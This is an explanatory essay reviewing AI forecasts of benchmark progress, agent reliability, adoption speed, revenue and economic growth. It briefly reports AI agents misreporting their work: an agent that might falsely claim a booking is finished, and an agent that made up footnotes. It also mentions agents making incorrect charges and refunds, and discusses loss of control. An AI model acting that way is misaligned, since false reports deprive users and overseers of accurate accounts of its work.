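Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed data formats. They also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

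- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing each time;
- robustness, or whether it copes with changed wording, formats and faults;
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The overall score averages the first three groups. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

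The measure of whether an agent succeeds consistently is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 on it, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five score 0.36 and three in five score only 0.04.

Overall reliability improved little in 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. But recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

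This is good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically rise with accuracy, but the scores don't show how dependable an agent is in the everyday sense, because the metrics are designed to be independent of accuracy. An agent that solves every task 10% of the time has a consistency of 0.64, and so does an agent that solves every task 90% of the time, even though the chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. An agent can therefore become much more useful while its reliability score stays flat. The study also used only two benchmarks and one software setup for each, and an AI model judged the safety violations.

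For automation, it may matter most whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. This improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. If an agent is right 90% of the time but its confidence doesn't show which 10% is wrong, a person has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues think such a system may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. They suggest that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the output.

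### Patel and Erdil expect later dates for other reasons

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, agrees that today's systems are much less useful than their scores suggest, but he rejects slow adoption as the reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls that explanation "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that skilled immigrants start contributing to an economy immediately, and that an AI that could really do their work would be even easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and employers could copy one that had already proved itself instead of taking a risk on each new hire. Since firms hire people all the time, he concludes that they would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if it were as capable as their staff.

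Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn that with training. Patel objects that nobody will build a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory, while a person picks up such tasks from a few comments and does a hundred of them a day. Patel also thinks AI companies don't expect models to have this ability soon, because they pay suppliers to build training environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. This is weaker evidence because, as he partly concedes, teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it.

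He measures AI's real ability mainly by revenue, which he expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without AI having automated all knowledge work. OpenAI alone had about $20 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2025, so four doublings would take it past $300 billion. AI companies' revenue has been growing much faster than four doublings by 2030 would require, so his revenue forecast may come true early. He has said that he would then look for further missing abilities, because past goals for AI turned out to be too easy. He may be right to do this, but it means that high revenue alone wouldn't refute him.

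Patel nevertheless expects human-level AI within a decade or two, by which he means AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected AI companies to release an early form of on-the-job learning in 2026 and thought human-level on-the-job learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect the first company to pull far ahead, because rivals would quickly copy each advance.

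In an interview with Patel, former Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil defended a forecast of about 30 years until AI can do literally everything a remote worker does. Tamay Besiroglu, who was interviewed with him, would shorten that by only five years or 20%. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's median date for American economic growth above 5% a year at roughly 2055 to 2060.

Erdil's reason for expecting slower effects is Moravec's paradox, which holds that many things people find easy, such as common sense and handling objects, are hard for machines. He gives more weight to slow progress on these skills than to fast progress on reasoning. A benchmark of difficult science questions mostly tests what machines are good at, so a rising score is weak evidence of how much remains before full automation. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* presents a related dispute about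 whether the transformation will come mainly from superhuman researchers or from automating everyday work. Erdil favours everyday work, so he infers less about the economy from a date for automated AI research than *AI 2027* does.

### What happens after the gap closes

All three positions imply modest effects for the next few years, but they lead to very different forecasts after that.

| | What is missing now | When it arrives | What follows |
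|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reliable products, and institutions that have reorganised to use them | Bit by bit, over decades | Gradual growth, with people specifying tasks and controlling AI |
| Patel | Learning on the job | In 10 to 20 years | Rapid adoption of billions of AI workers that share what they learn |
| Erdil | Common sense, independent action and physical skills | In about 30 years or more | Growth above 5% a year as AI automates most of the economy |

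Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap never closes all at once, so they treat slow adoption today as a fair guide to slow adoption later. Patel disagrees because he thinks firms are waiting for an ability that would remove most of the difficulty of adoption. On his view, economic data should stay weak until shortly before the effects become very large.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect less from the most capable systems. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where computing power lets machines far surpass people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are among the few claims in the essay that a capability test could refute.

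### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

If firms can hire AI workers as Patel imagines, AI could do much of the work of adopting AI. Coding agents already seem to do some of the later stages of software development. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI still sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. Some of the slowest steps also depend on laws or coordination between institutions, and more capable software may not speed these up. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is clear.

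Critics also doubt that past technologies are a good guide to how AI will spread, because AI reaches users much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users after about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were curious early users, and that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. They acknowledge that early internet users had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections, whereas a new AI model is available to everyone at once, but they think this makes AI spread only slightly faster.

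One of their own examples suggests that the effect could be larger. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. But receiving a better answer without asking for it is a much smaller change than reorganising one's work.

Revenue is the critics' best evidence of rapid adoption. One commenter on Second Thoughts argued that anecdotes about businesses struggling to integrate AI deserve little weight next to the revenue trend. But revenue shows that firms are paying for AI, which belongs to the third stage of the framework, and firms can pay for AI without having reorganised around it.

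### Do the gains of 2026 count against the argument?

Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a disappointing model shouldn't win them supporters and that a breakthrough shouldn't lose them any. This follows from their theory, but it also means that the rapid gains of 2026 can count against them only if they reach the later stages. In May 2026, their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, described the journalist Derek Thompson's case that the economy still looked normal, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and employment and wages rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). These figures are equally consistent with slow diffusion and with Patel's view.

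The same month, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that nobody had checked whether the agents had copied existing software. Still, they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They consider it effectively impossible to build benchmarks for work of this length, so they recommend more such "open-world evaluations", in which researchers set an agent one long, realistic task and report in detail what happened.

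AI research is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because AI companies adopt their own models quickly, which could shrink the long deployment rounds in the example above to weeks. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts building better versions of itself (recursive self-improvement). The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic is a step in that direction, though the feedback loop still seems too weak to sustain itself.

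Kapoor and Narayanan rely on slow adoption to limit the risk of losing control of AI, but they don't claim it protects against misuse. They note that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company to cause harm, so their views on misuse depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. On loss of control, they argue that an organisation would test a system on less important work before trusting it with serious decisions, and that a system that took commands too literally would fail those tests. Their argument fits a hospital or a bank better than an AI company, which uses its most capable agents internally before anyone outside has tried them.

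### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of AI 2027. Asterisk published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

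Most of their agreement is about the period before "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Until then, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When it automates one part of a job or a research process, another part becomes the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal at all.

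Both sides thought it possible that a single AI system would saturate nearly every existing benchmark, including SWE-bench and RE-Bench, by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that there is a large gap between such scores and real-world usefulness, but disagreed about its size. AI 2027 treats RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of METR tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

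None of the five forecasters would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time, but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident or lie about having finished. The AI 2027 forecasters expect developers to fix such failures in AI within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

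Both sides expect saturated benchmarks, so those can't settle the dispute, and neither can a failed flight booking before 2030. Faster AI research could, because AI 2027 expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold it back. Another possible test is how much practice AI needs. One reader of the statement asked whether a system might learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If it could, slow deployment would no longer be much of an obstacle to learning.

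Narayanan said that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The footnotes that an agent made up in Epoch AI's test suggest that this hadn't happened by February 2026. For the longer term, he and Kapoor plan to turn their agent leaderboard into an early-warning system that would show when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large real-world effects.

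The statement already fits the AI 2027 side less well than it did. When it was made, Kokotajlo's, Lifland's and Larsen's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, two to four years later than in April 2025. They "only barely" agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world early that year would look basically as it did at the time of the statement. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They expect that to lead quickly to strong AGI, so their forecast is now hard to reconcile with the shared picture of 2029.

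Earlier in the year, the Second Thoughts commenter noted that, by the AI 2027 authors' own estimate, AI's speedup of software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework gives them little reason to change their forecasts in response to such swings, because research inside an AI company is only the first of their four stages.

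## Have forecasters underestimated benchmarks and overestimated economic effects?

The evidence only partly supports the common view among people who follow AI forecasting that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its economic effects. If this were a stable bias, anyone could correct for it by moving benchmark forecasts earlier and economic ones later. Forecasts made before 2023 did tend to underestimate benchmark progress, but later ones have done so less consistently. The economic claim is largely untested, because almost no forecasts about growth or jobs have come due. The clearest economic result so far is for AI companies' revenue, which forecasters greatly underestimated.

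### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions into one forecast. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned questions there about AI progress, in a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis that sorted them into four kinds: benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators.

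Each forecast was a full probability distribution, so the analyst could look up where the true value had landed in it. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of the true values should land in each tenth of their distributions. Across all the questions combined, they did, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Benchmark results landed too often in the upper part, which means that forecasters had underestimated them. Results for computing power and numbers of papers landed too often in the lower part. The economic results were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could easily explain the difference.

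This analysis is the best support for the common claim, but its economic questions were about share prices, such as the market value of certain technology companies and the weight of IT firms in the S&P 500. Share prices depend on interest rates and investor mood as well as on AI, and they don't measure whether anyone's work became more productive. The other questions had similar problems. The questions on computing power included the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and sometimes have no AI chips. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

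The forecasts weren't very informative either. Metaculus uses a log score, which rewards giving a high probability to what happened. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of the same type, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Older checks of Metaculus had found no clear bias. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, and 34 questions from a smaller tournament in 2019 and 2020 showed no bias.

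### What superforecasters missed in 2022

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. Over four months, the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

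By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

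| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four errors are in the same direction, but the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the errors aren't independent. The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate.

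Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. These errors look like the pattern people claim for AI, with fast progress in the laboratory and slow deployment, but they are only weak evidence about AI because software doesn't need factories and pipelines in the same way.

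The tournament can't yet show whether forecasters overestimate AI's economic effects, because its questions on labour force participation in rich countries and on the share of American GDP from software and information services don't resolve until 2030.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Forecasters who were more accurate in the short run didn't hold systematically different views about long-term risk, so a good record on benchmarks is little help in choosing between forecasts of catastrophe.

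### Benchmark forecasts improve and revenue surprises

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The respondents were very different from the forecasters of 2022. Most had come through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

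| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
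| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous. Those who were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified argued, correctly, that companies train their models specifically to do well on it, but the score rose by only about four fifths as much as the median forecaster had expected.

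Some of this accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still submitting forecasts, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median was accurate because it combined both groups. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so it's unclear exactly how much of the rise in scores was progress.

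Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but by a margin that chance could explain. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect automation to take decades, as Ege Erdil does. So a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't settle the dispute about timelines.

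The participants also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for "model autonomy", which covers abilities such as self-improvement. Both ratings rose to medium. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance. Many had reasoned that a model was unlikely to help an expert invent a new kind of threat, but OpenAI's definition of a high rating also covered a model that gave people with basic training meaningful help with a known one. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, so they depend on its caution as well as on what its models can do. Still, the error suggests that forecasters can underestimate dangerous capabilities, not just benchmark scores.

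Revenue was the largest surprise. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. The outdated figure therefore explains around two fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating the companies' growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold during 2025.

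Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. More than 85% of these ranges contained it for three of the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. If that figure were typical, revenue ranges would need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain the true value 80% of the time. But the 111 revenue ranges all concern the same outcome, so one unusual year could have made careful forecasters look overconfident.

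Public concern about technology hardly rose, although the median forecaster expected it to increase about fivefold. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought AI's effect on jobs would drive the increase, so their error was close to an overestimate of economic effects. The result doesn't show that the effect on jobs was small, because people can lose jobs without naming technology as the country's main problem.

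Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. It mentioned revenue as a possible exception, and revenue is a large one because it is the survey's only measure of what anyone was willing to pay for AI. The results for *AI 2027* also reversed this pattern, since OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure for 2025 while the SWE-bench Verified score fell well short.

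### A forecaster who was wrong in the opposite direction

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. When she scored her answers in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this is the opposite of the mistake forecasters are usually thought to make, though she thought she had probably made the usual mistake in earlier years.

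She overestimated the scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the top score jumped about a week after she registered her forecast. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion, but she didn't think the misreading explained her error, because she had multiplied the organisers' starting figure by the growth she expected. With the correct starting figure, the same growth would have given about $24 billion, and she would have been "only somewhat" too pessimistic.

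One person's answers to a dozen questions can't establish a bias, and a forecaster who does well overall isn't typical. Her answers do show that someone can overestimate benchmark scores and underestimate revenue in the same year, so correcting one forecast is no reason to correct the other in the opposite direction.

Cotra also published forecasts for 2026, which come due on 31 December.

| Quantity | Late 2025 | Median for the end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
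|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Highest ECI score | 154 | 169 | not given |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |

Her ECI forecast extends the existing trend of about 15 points a year, and her time horizon forecast implies a doubling every 5.2 months. By spring, METR's estimate of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the 20th percentile of her forecast. She described her revenue forecast as roughly a fivefold rise, but $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold rise would reach about $150 billion. If revenue kept growing at the eightfold annual rate that Todd reported for the first part of 2026, it would have reached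 $110 billion in about August, so she may have underestimated revenue for a second year.

### An expert forecast almost reached within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's suite by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was just above the public's median and just below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

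The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was the average since 2019, but horizons had doubled faster than that for more than two years. At four months per doubling, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 6.4 hours by the end of December. In the panel's longer forecast, the median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, which implies an even slower doubling time of around 20 months from April 2026. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

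The panel probably underestimated the benchmark, though its forecast runs until the end of December. Even if the forecast proves too low, that wouldn't mean the panel misjudged AI ability, because METR's interval for Mythos Preview is wide and METR judged that companies already had unreleased models at about that level early in the year. If METR is right, the panel was partly forecasting when a company would let METR publish a result for a model the company had already built.

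The panel's forecasts of general AI progress are harder to interpret. In an earlier round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists which description would fit best. Critics objected that even the slow scenario, the lowest option, was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" includes outcomes with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some participants thought AI had already reached it. Both points may be right, but then two people can choose "slow" when one expects stagnation and the other large gains.

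The question's wording caused a second problem. The institute had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but first reported the answers as probabilities, which can differ from shares. For example, someone would answer 30% whether they were certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" or thought that outcome only slightly more likely than not. The institute changed its description of the results after the criticism.

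Meanwhile, the panel has raised its expectations of AI's impact on society. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' average for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group, have moved closer to the experts, though this doesn't show who was right.

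### Growth and jobs are still open

Forecasts of growth and employment need separate treatment because most of them concern 2030 or later and can't be checked yet. The best-known failed forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, which had a 2021 deadline. But it was one person's view of one occupation, and it concerned AI's ability rather than employment, so it doesn't show how well forecasters in general predict jobs.

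Many of the newer predictions differ widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also reviews estimates of how much AI will add each year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates about 0.07 percentage points, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. The periods these forecasts cover have not yet ended.

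Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey of such forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The table gives the economists' medians, first with no assumptions about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

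| Measure for the United States | Recent value | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |

Taken together, the expert forecasts under rapid progress are for growth of around 4%, because people who work on AI expected 5.3% a year by 2050, more than economists did. Even 2.5% is higher than most official and commercial forecasts for the years to 2030, which are around 2%. Until at least 2030, the economists expect a smaller gain from AI than the one from computers and the internet in the late 1990s.

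They nevertheless gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, using the same three scenarios as the expert panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the same survey, lists their reasons for expecting so little growth despite that progress. Many cited slow diffusion, pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

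Benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities do not affect these scenario forecasts, because the organisers told participants to count a capability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The rapid-progress scenario therefore assumes that the systems work in practice. The 3.3% forecast reflects the delay and other obstacles that would remain even then, which the economists think would hold back most of the effect.

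It is tempting to conclude that AI capabilities hardly matter to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlighted the finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts comes from differences between the scenarios. A simple formula shows why this share is small:

variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × (g_rapid − g_other)²

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, and the two g's are the growth rates expected with and without it. The economists put p at 14%, and their median growth forecasts for 2030 differ by about 0.9 percentage points between the two scenarios, which gives a variance between scenarios of about 0.1. The total variance of their forecasts is about 2.2, so the scenarios account for just under 5% of it. If they had expected 10% growth under rapid progress, the share would be about three quarters. The small share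 follows from their belief that growth would respond weakly to better AI, so it isn't separate evidence for that belief.

About 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger, more European and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the main results little, but the researchers couldn't adjust for the possibility that people willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire were unusually interested in AI.

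Evidence about jobs so far is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall that was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. When a forecast about jobs comes due, people may still disagree about whether AI caused the result. Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), wrote that most economists still see little evidence of disruption but have started to take seriously the possibility that it will come soon.

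### Why revenue, productivity and jobs can diverge

AI companies' revenue doesn't show how much AI adds to GDP, because that revenue is also a cost to their customers. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on AI tools that turn out to be useless. The AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, but the firm has higher costs and no extra output, so its own contribution to GDP falls by the same amount and total GDP doesn't change. If the tools instead free up $3 million of labour, which the firm uses to produce more, GDP rises by more than $1 million, though the AI company's revenue is the same.

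The economists' survey implies an American economy of roughly $24 trillion in 2025. The median forecaster underestimated AI revenue by $14 billion, which is about 0.06% of that, and some of the revenue came from other countries. An error that looks very large in a forecast of the AI industry would be too small to notice in a forecast of economic growth.

Productivity can also rise without much revenue, if competition makes AI cheap or if people use free versions at work. And it can rise without appearing in GDP growth, because

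growth in output ≈ growth in the number of workers + growth in output per worker

In the economists' rapid scenario, the share of adults who work or look for work falls to about 59% by 2030, which shrinks the workforce by about 1.1% a year before population growth. Without assuming rapid progress, it shrinks by 0.5% a year. By this rough calculation, rapid progress adds about 1.4 points a year to output per worker but only 0.8 points to GDP growth. The calculation combines medians from separate questions and ignores unemployment, but it shows that a forecaster could correctly predict a large productivity gain and still see modest GDP growth because fewer people were working.

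AI's effect on jobs depends on what firms do with the time it saves. If they sell more, employment can stay the same while productivity and output rise. If demand for their product is fixed, they need fewer people, and output doesn't rise. In the GitHub study, the time saved on writing code had not yet led to more of what customers wanted. Firms still paid for the tools, so the toolmakers' revenue rose.

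AI's effects also show up in these measures at different times. A company pays for AI in the month it subscribes, but its productivity may not improve until it has reorganised, and it may not change its staffing until a year after that. Forecasters who were right about the size of every effect but assumed that all of them arrived at once would underestimate revenue and overestimate the effect on jobs in the same year.

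### What correction the record justifies

Forecasters predicting benchmark scores a year or two ahead should start from the measured trend and expect less only with good reason. The superforecasters of 2022 expected much lower scores than AI reached, and in May AI almost reached the 2026 panel's forecast for the end of the year. But the record doesn't justify forecasting faster progress than the trend, which is roughly the mistake people made on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

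Correcting for underestimated benchmark progress usually shifts dates only slightly. The panel's experts expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, while a four-month doubling time gives 6.4, a difference of 0.9 doublings, or slightly less than four months. Correcting for a sevenfold overstatement, like the one METR found in code review, delays a milestone by 11 months. A forecaster who started from the experts' path and made both corrections would end up about seven months later than someone who made neither. Both corrections can apply because a model can score higher than forecasters expected and still be less useful than its score suggests.

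The forecasters' background matters as much as the direction of their bias. The 2025 survey attracted people who already expected fast progress, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. The 2022 superforecasters were generalists who had done well on geopolitical questions, and their forecasts were much too low. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasting has improved, because the groups and time spans differed. The 2022 group forecast results up to three years away, while the 2025 group forecast one year ahead and already knew about reasoning models. No one has given both kinds of forecasters the same questions for long enough to separate these causes.

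The evidence supports higher revenue forecasts with wider ranges, at least while revenue is growing this fast. This correction should not carry over to forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive, even those that start from revenue, because revenue also rises when more customers buy existing models.

The record doesn't justify adjusting forecasts of growth or jobs up or down. The evidence that forecasters overestimate economic effects comes from a few share-price questions whose bias could be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason to lower the economists' 2.5%. Revenue did beat expectations, but 0.06% of GDP is weak evidence of the much larger effect that would justify raising the forecast.

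Some better evidence should arrive by spring 2027, when it should be possible to check the economists' survey's forecasts of American growth and labour productivity for 2026 and of the largest AI company's revenue that December. The survey also includes a longer-term forecast of the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which was between 1.3% and 5.4% in late 2024. If that share is still low in 2030 while AI does well on realistic work, slow diffusion becomes the more likely explanation for weak growth. If the share is high but output per hour has barely improved, the tools are probably less useful than their scores suggest.

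## Could slow adoption end in an abrupt economic shock?

Slow adoption could end in a shock if AI can already do far more work than firms use it for and something makes many firms catch up at once. Forecasts of modest growth mostly assume that firms will catch up gradually.

A deployment overhang is usable AI capability that nobody has put to use yet. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) describes the same situation, in which models can do complex tasks but businesses, schools and regulators lack the plans and safeguards to use them.

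### A minimal model of the overhang

Let P be the share of all work that AI could do profitably and U the share that it actually does. The simplest assumption is that firms close a fixed fraction of the gap each year:

growth in U per year = a × (P − U)

The closing rate, a, stands for everything that affects how fast firms adopt AI, such as budgets, approvals and retraining. In the table, U starts at 5% and P stays constant.

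| Work AI could do (P) | Closing rate (a) | Initial growth in U | U after one year | U after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 3.5 points a year | 8% | 19% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 17.5 points a year | 19% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 points a year | 5.5% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 points a year | 7% | 10% |

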